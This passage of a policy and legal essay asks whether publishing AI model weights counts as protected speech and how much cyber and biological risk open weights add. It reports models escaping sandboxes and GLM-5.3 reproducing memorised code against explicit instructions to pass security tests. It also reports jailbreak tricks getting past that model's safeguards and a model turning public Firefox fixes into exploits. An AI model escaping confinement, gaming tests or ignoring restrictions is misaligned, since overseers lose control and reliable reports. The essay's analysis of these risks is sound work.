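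Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling weights before publication than they had with encryption. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. But the gap is still only about three months, and the strongest open model is Chinese. An American rule could stop an American release without stopping a comparable Chinese one. Published weights are about as easy to copy as PGP.

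Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool. The Ninth Circuit panel observed that people risk exposing their credit card and bank details whenever they communicate electronically, and that encryption could restore some of their lost privacy. Models also help defenders by finding software flaws before criminals do, but attackers can use the same ability to break in. Which side gains more depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws. This may favour defenders in well-maintained software, but less so in biology, because human immune systems can't be updated as software can.

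The legal comparison between weights and encryption source code is weakest on readability. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both rested on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from one another. Rozenshtein argues that weights are closer to object code, because even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection for weights. Publishers can reply that researchers do learn from weights by analysing them, but that is a different argument from the one that won the encryption cases.

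Weakening encryption also differs from restricting a model. Thieves and foreign spies can find a weakness built into encryption for the police, so it endangers every user. This danger outlasted the export rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. A model that refuses to help with nerve agents doesn't expose its other users in this way. It may annoy a toxicologist or hinder a security tester, and these problems matter, but they affect particular people with particular requests. Arguments against backdoors in encryption therefore don't transfer well to safeguards in models.

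Most advocates of comparing open weights to encryption rely on the practical lesson. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told the Commerce Department that the encryption debate showed why restrictions on open weights would slow innovation and hurt American competitiveness without reducing risk. R Street's *Model Panic* likens the risks of open models to those of open-source cryptography and argues that policymakers should ask what restricting access would achieve.

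EFF made the constitutional comparison in 2026, in a dispute over closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concludes that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. This is the old futility argument, although here the government did gain safeguards in return for lifting the order.

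EFF mistakenly calls the letter an executive order, but its main objection doesn't depend on that. EFF argues that officials imposed the control on one company without clear and fair standards, while leaving similar models alone. It concedes that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, if they are rational and evenhanded.

This is the most useful part of the comparison, because unchecked official discretion also troubled the *Bernstein* majority. The objection has legal force under the First Amendment only if weights count as speech, but a legislature can act on it even if they don't. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Judging by what was missing in Bernstein's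 case, such a system would need specific grounds for refusal, a firm deadline for each decision and prompt court review.

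## Is publishing weights protected as free speech?

No American court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether publishing model weights is protected speech. The encryption cases concerned source code, and most recent AI lawsuits concern models that companies host themselves. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, a startup called Legion sued the government, but the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* concerns damage to its business. Fable 5 is also a closed model. Predictions therefore rest on cases about other kinds of code.

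A judge would first ask whether a file of weights is expression. If it isn't, the First Amendment does not apply, and the government needs only a rational basis for restricting the file. If it is, the judge would ask whether the law restricts the file for its content or its function, which determines how strong the government's justification must be. A law that requires permission before publication also raises the problem of prior restraint.

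### Are weights expression?

Rozenshtein thinks weights are not protected as free speech, because people use them mainly to make machines act. One objection is that raw seismograph readings are as unreadable as weights, yet the First Amendment may well protect scientific data. Rozenshtein replies that people want a model so they can run it, and rarely as a description of anything.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, also argues that publishing weights usually fails both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. The test asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it, but nobody writes the weights or can read them.

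Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis separates an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights, and points out that only the algorithms are instructions, while the weights are data. In a language model, the weights encode a huge body of human speech that the developer selected and arranged, and the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expressive. A model trained on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a CD or the bytes of a digital photograph either.

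Paradis is right that weights are not instructions in the ordinary sense, but they determine what the program does, so replacing the weights file changes a chatbot completely. The comparison with a CD is also strained, because a CD player reproduces a recorded song, while a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts that models abstract from their sources far more than a recording does, but sees no precedent that makes this difference decisive.

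The argument from selection is stronger for a small model with an obvious slant than for a general model trained on much of the internet. Some uncensored models may therefore have a better claim to be expression than the models they derive from, which may make them harder for legislators to restrict. Hartford, for example, made his version of WizardLM without refusals as a matter of principle. Rozenshtein would apply the First Amendment to releases that are themselves a protest, for example against AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the protest.

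Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Rozenshtein takes a similar position, while Paradis takes nearly the opposite one, giving algorithms the weaker protection.

### DVD decryption and printable guns

Two lines of cases show how courts treat files that people want mainly for their function. In 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. The law applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a disc, and the judges held that this capability was not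 speech.

*Corley* also distinguished between audiences. The First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, may protect what a program communicates to an ordinary user, and does protect code, even object code, that one programmer sends to inform another. Weights could fit any of these descriptions, depending on who downloads them and why.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department had the files taken offline in 2013 under its export rules and settled with the company in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the dispute then moved to New Jersey, where the attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter and the legislature made it a crime to distribute such code to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

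On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". People who claim protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Krause rejected the comparison the Sixth Circuit drew in *Junger* between source code and a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. Calling the files "information" did not help the company either, because courts treat aeronautical charts as products even though they convey information. That treatment is a problem for Paradis's argument that weights are data.

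Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what they did or what ideas they carried, and it had declined an offer to add those details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for expressive code.

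A publisher of weights would begin with a weak case on most of these points, because the file resembles object code and nearly everyone who downloads it wants to run it. But a careful publisher would describe the researchers who study the weights themselves and what they learn. Because the test concerns a particular use, the same weights might count as speech when a laboratory releases them for study but not when someone uploads a compressed copy to run on laptops.

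The Supreme Court may change this test. Defense Distributed argues in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit considered function too early, and should have left it, as *Junger* did, for the later question of how far the government may regulate. The company says that a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test within about two weeks. According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case. If it takes the case and adopts *Junger*'s order of analysis, publishers of weights will find it easier to have their free-speech claims heard, though not necessarily to win.

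### Content, function and the level of scrutiny

Laws that restrict speech because of its content normally face strict scrutiny, the test that Montana wrote into its right-to-compute law. Laws aimed at something else that burden speech incidentally face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. Under this test, the law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest.

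In a Lawfare article on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor later vetoed, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein call the free speech objection to the bill "quite weak". They argue that the bill would have restricted the release of some weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have upheld this kind of restriction even for source code. Preventing mass casualties would easily count as an important interest, they argue, since the Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as preserving access to broadcast television. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object if regulators rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or deliberately set standards that no model could meet.

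Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws about the size, development or distribution of language models, and suggests that legislators regulate algorithms or harmful outputs instead. These alternatives work poorly for open-weight models. Dangerous and harmless models run on much the same code, and much of that code is already public. A ban on harmful outputs gives companies that host models a reason to block such outputs, but when people run a model at home, the police can only look for offenders afterwards.

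Function and content are harder to separate in a language model because its function is often to produce text. A computer virus wipes a disk, while a model might explain how to grow a pathogen, and officials who test for that danger have to read its answers. A judge could reasonably call a rule that restricts models on that basis content-based. The distinction is easier to maintain when a model acts as an agent and breaks into a network itself, because the rule then targets something the software does.

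Even a content-based rule can survive if the danger is serious. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, including training in international law. It did so even though it accepted that the ban depended on what the advisers said and applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s. In January 2025 the Court also upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it barred from American platforms. It assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data collection was unrelated to the videos' content. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation. The decision supports laws about spying or sabotage more than laws about what a model tells its users.

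Thorlin (2026) is more pessimistic about regulation, and argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Are a model's answers speech?

Even if weights are not speech, banning them might violate the rights of people who want to use them. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not protected expression, but argues that most people use models through a hosted service and don't need the weights. This argument is weaker for people who can't send confidential material to a company's servers, or who want lawful answers that the hosted services refuse to give.

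In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs for two reasons. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set alignment goals and design guardrails. EFF makes the related argument that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models.

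Salib and colleagues disagree in the joint Lawfare article, arguing that ChatGPT's answers are not messages from the developer or the user. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing, and can name a favourite Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees with the choice. They would treat a general model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself.

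Barthold's argument about receiving ideas is better than the argument about editorial control, because it works even if no human meant to say anything. The editorial control argument is open to a question Justice Barrett raised in *Moody* about whether a person with First Amendment rights has really made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. That argument also helps the developer more than the user, because once somebody strips the guardrails from a downloaded model, its answers no longer reflect the original developer's choices about what to refuse.

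Editorial control could also make it harder to require safeguards. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she disagreed with. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) applies this reasoning to Claude, which Anthropic trains on a written constitution. A developer might similarly object to a law that required it to train its model to refuse certain requests. The objection would be strong if the law prescribed the model's opinions on abortion, but much weaker if it only required the model to withhold recipes for nerve agents.

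Courts have been cautious about treating AI outputs as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's words were speech. In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge regarded personalised feeds for minors as a mirror of the users' own interests, not as speech. A chatbot also responds to its user, but the comparison is limited because a chatbot supplies words and facts that the user didn't have. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a victim of a mass shooting at Florida State University is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence. She says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan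 the shooting. Cases like these will probably lead to a ruling on outputs before there is one on weights.

### Foreign developers, hosts and owners

The right to receive ideas matters here because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Under a 2020 Supreme Court decision, foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, probably could not challenge an American ban on the model on those grounds, but its American users might. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing, because the law violated the rights of the Americans to whom the mail was addressed. To rely on *Lamont*, users would still have to show that a model, or its output, is more like published speech than a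 machine.

If weights are speech, hosts get some protection too. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that the seller knew its contents. A law that made Hugging Face liable for every unlawful file among its millions of models, even those it didn't know about, would have the same defect. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court protected the possession of obscene material at home, though it later refused to extend this to child pornography. If the First Amendment applies to weights, bans on possessing or privately running a model would therefore be harder to defend than bans on publishing one.

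### Licences and prior restraint

American courts are more suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance than of punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in the nearest precedent for a hazardous model, a federal judge in 1979 barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

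Licensing systems for speech can be lawful if they include safeguards, which the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it and was convicted, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed the conviction because the board had no deadline and an exhibitor who lost had to start a lawsuit and wait. It set three requirements:

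- The censor must prove that the material is unprotected. The applicant does not have to prove that it is lawful.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and any ban before the court rules may only preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

These requirements may not all apply to weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that officials who issue park event permits need not follow *Freedman*, because they don't judge what the speakers will say, but that they do need clear standards that a court can review. A licence based purely on whether a model can break into computers might fall under *Thomas*, while one based on reading the model's answers would be closer to film censorship.

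Even so, Vagle's advice to build such protections into any licensing system seems sensible. Deadlines and court review are a fairly small burden on the government, and if the courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a system without them.

The federal government has so far avoided the problem by asking developers to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets them submit certain advanced models for a security review of up to 30 days before release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement. But HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". Whether the review is voluntary matters because informal government pressure can also be a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it disliked,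 with reminders that it could recommend prosecution.

Publishers who object to a restriction need to act quickly. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, a case Masnick and Gellis cover on the blog Techdirt. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that in September the judge declined to treat the alleged loss of speech rights as irreparable because xAI had taken almost three months to sue.

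### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer has trained a model on virology papers and wants to publish the weights.

The first law bans publishing a model's weights if, in a government test, the model helps untrained people produce a dangerous virus much more than a search engine does. The developer would argue that researchers study the weights and that the test depends on what the model says. Even if a judge accepted both points, the ban would have a good chance of surviving because it addresses a grave danger and doesn't restrict other models. It would be vulnerable if the threshold covered ordinary textbook knowledge, or if an equally capable model were already available from abroad. The judge in *Karn* refused to consider foreign availability, but a court applying strict scrutiny would probably ask what the ban achieved.

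The second law, which bans models that express scepticism about vaccines, would almost certainly fail even if weights are not speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), as Krause explains, the Supreme Court assumed that data about doctors' prescriptions was a mere commodity, but still struck down a law restricting its sale because the state was trying to suppress a message it disliked. Salib and colleagues accept in the joint Lawfare article that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a similar First Amendment obstacle to regulating what goes into the documents that set out a model's values. A ban on "unaligned" models could run into this problem by accident if its test of refusals included political or religious questions alongside questions about weapons, because the state would then be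 deciding which opinions a model may express.

The third law requires a Commerce Department licence for every release and sets no deadline. If weights are speech and officials judge the model's content, the law fails under *Freedman*, however dangerous the model is. The developer might not have to apply for a licence before challenging the law, since Freedman never submitted his film. If *Thomas* governs instead, the outcome depends on whether the law gives officials clear standards, and the lack of a deadline would count against it because officials could refuse a licence by never answering. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment does not limit the delay, and the developer can challenge it only under ordinary administrative law.

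### Article 10 in Europe

A European court would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, interprets this broadly. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), it applied Article 10 to a company that wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite dish, because the article protects the means of transmitting information as well as its content. In 2013 it accepted that two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had exercised this freedom, but upheld their convictions for helping users infringe copyright. The court does not appear to have ruled on model weights, but after these cases a government would struggle to argue that Article 10 does not cover them at all.

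The argument would be about whether the restriction is justified. It must have a clear basis in law, pursue an aim listed in Article 10, such as national security, public safety or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing need and is proportionate to that need. National authorities have some latitude in judging necessity. The hazard-based ban could satisfy these conditions if its hazard test were sound. The ban on vaccine scepticism would have a slightly better chance than in the United States, because protecting health is a listed aim, but a blanket ban on a viewpoint would be hard to call proportionate.

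Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints, but the Court examines them closely. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites over one page that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk. It said that such blocking needs a strict legal framework with effective court review. A licence requirement with no deadline would be hard to defend under Article 10 too.

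The Court has also considered whether a ban is still justified once the material is available elsewhere. British courts stopped newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the Court accepted the ban until the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret. A government that banned a model after copies had spread abroad would face the same objection. It would have a better answer than Britain did, because a dangerous model can do new harm each time another person runs it, even after it has stopped being secret.

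## How much danger do open weights add?

Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, a government that banned the publication of a model would have to show what harm the ban prevents. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and closed models, so the harm from a release depends on how much it adds to what they can do without it. Researchers call this the marginal risk. It has grown considerably since 2024 for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons is thinner and conflicting.

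### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted anyone who calls open models dangerous to go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could cause without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or software updates.
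4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In one example from the paper, open models seemed to add little to the danger from attackers hunting for software flaws in 2024, because both attackers and defenders already had automated tools that bombard a program with random input. In another, open image generators made it much easier to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and victims had few defences. Most of the earlier studies the paper reviewed had skipped some of the steps. For example, a legislator can learn little from a study of whether a chatbot could help someone obtain a pathogen unless it also tests people who have only a search engine.

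In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, applied the same idea in a report on open weights. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

The cyber half of that evidence is now out of date, even though open models are about as far behind closed ones as they were then. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B a week before the NTIA report, and by Raschka's measure it was 71 days behind the closed models at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. But the best closed models of 2024 could do little damage on their own, while those of 2026 can find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it, called an exploit. An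 open model two months behind the best closed ones is therefore much more dangerous than it used to be.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the baseline. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as harmful as possible. It found that they were less capable than its closed model o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. That is a reasonable argument for one release, but the next developer can count gpt-oss as part of the baseline, and a dozen releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot. A regulator that relied on marginal risk alone might never find a release worth stopping, so it would also need a fixed limit on any open model's capabilities.

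### Measuring the gap

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. They also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For each open model, the testers then looked for the earlier closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

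Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it rests on fewer tests. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index. On 16 October, it estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind closed models on this index, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

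Raschka's estimate of about three months, from 3 December, uses an index of general ability.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

- The clocks differ. AISI counts from one release to the other, while Epoch counts back from the day of its analysis. GLM-5.3's weights had been out for over a month by then, so a count from release would bring Epoch's figure down to five or six months. Raschka's figure was 64 days at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and had reached 93 by December. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.
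- Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Epoch also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.
- Open models lag further in some skills than in others. On its general index, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the gap is about seven, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

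Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows that a model can be much further behind in hacking than it is overall. Raschka puts it 95 days behind overall at release. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

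Public tests can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the security company Irregular hid new flaws in open-source programs and found that GLM-5.3 often recalled the original code from its training. This recall contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so recall distorts the scores of both open and closed models,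 though not necessarily by the same amount.

Four to seven months is the best available estimate for a law about hacking. Raschka's estimate of three months is more useful for choosing a model for general office work.

### How long do defenders have?

Suppose a closed model shows at the start of January 2027 that it can break into hospital networks without human help. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model will be able to do the same between May and August. Suppose also that the developer gives security teams access at once, and they need two months to find and fix the flaws the model exploits. If hospitals take another three months to install the fixes, they will be ready in June. That is two months early if the open model arrives in August, but a month late if it arrives in May. A rule that delayed publication by even a few weeks could therefore matter,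 if every developer with a comparable model obeyed it.

The first open model with this ability would probably need a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. So by January 2028, a model with the same ability might run on a home computer.

Something close to this happened in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to its analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In June a senior AISI official said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source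 AI closes gap with frontier models*).

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at first for selected partners, and published the weights on 4 September, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement. Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues say it has strong abilities of the same kind, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close behind. Epoch scores it five points lower. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of thirteen multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

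The evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with better security. The two did about equally well, although neither completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made, but Kimi repeated it within the estimated time.

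Keeping Mythos Preview closed therefore gave defenders a head start of five to seven months. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made such limits pointless by late June. That claim seems too strong, given how many flaws defenders found before an open model could do similar work.

But a head start loses value if defenders publish their fixes too early. Mozilla often publishes the code for a security fix to its Firefox browser before it sends users the update. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to work backwards from these fixes to the flaws. The model built a web page that could read files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. The method worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing costs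 were about $1,000 for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole project. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no working attack.

Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can send them to users. This would not require restricting models, and it would also help against attackers who use closed models.

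### Misuse so far

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert had pointed out that little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but that was before a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert is nervous about the claim but still largely stands by it, partly because a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get victims to visit the page.

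Black October is weak evidence about open weights in particular. A jump in the number of known flaws may mean that defenders are finding more, and people who disclose flaws don't usually say which model, if any, they used. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks. Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, probably because criminals still earn enough from old, unfixed ones.

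The most direct report of an attack comes from the security company Dream. According to Axios, its researchers found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack may not have involved an open-weight model, though, because an open-source agent program can send its requests to a closed one.

Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It knew this because the requests had passed through its servers, and it closed the accounts. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, the developer can't see their requests, so the shortage of confirmed cases involving open weights is only mildly reassuring.

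The harm from open weights is best documented for images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, has reported since 2023 that offenders use open image generators to produce it. Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between images and hacking was right for 2024, but the danger open weights add in hacking is now much closer to the danger they add in images. An attacker who lacks the skill to write an exploit can have GLM-5.3 write one, and in Fasano and colleagues' tests simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. The same tricks never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but Irregular and Ament's team also met no refusals.

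### Biology

Models contain a great deal of information about dangerous biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons.

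Answering questions well is different from uplift, the term researchers use for helping a novice make something. Two trials of closed models tested uplift directly and got different results. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

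The most likely explanation is that models help a lot with planning but much less with the manual skill that laboratory work takes. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which open models have since overtaken. A repeat with GLM-5.3 might produce different results.

The case for restricting open models in biology therefore depends less on proof that they help attackers than on the harm one successful attack could do. An engineered virus could kill far more people than a browser exploit. Someone who gives more weight to the laboratory result can reasonably argue that governments should first control the equipment and made-to-order DNA that an attacker would also need.

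### Models that nobody can recall

Misuse needs a person with bad intentions. A misaligned model could cause harm even when its user means none.

In the summer of 2026, independent security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had left their sandbox, a sealed test environment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED story republished by ChinaTechNews, also mentions agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of test environments, so the incident isn't evidence that open models are more misaligned than closed ones. It also doesn't establish that Kimi K3 was trying to escape human control, since an agent may leave a sandbox through a gap simply because its task requires something outside.

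Anthropic can correct or withdraw its model for every user, but every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 will keep behaving as before.

GLM-5.3 has a related fault. According to Pogorelec, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular explicitly told it not to, and reached the right answers that way. Ignoring restrictions like this is a nuisance in a coding assistant, but it could do real damage in an agent with access to a company's network. Each company that runs the model has to discover the habit for itself. Irregular advises them to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its results.

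Hardware gives some protection for now. A rogue agent would need powerful servers to run copies of the largest open models, and the owners of those servers can turn them off. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve.

### Benefits on the other side

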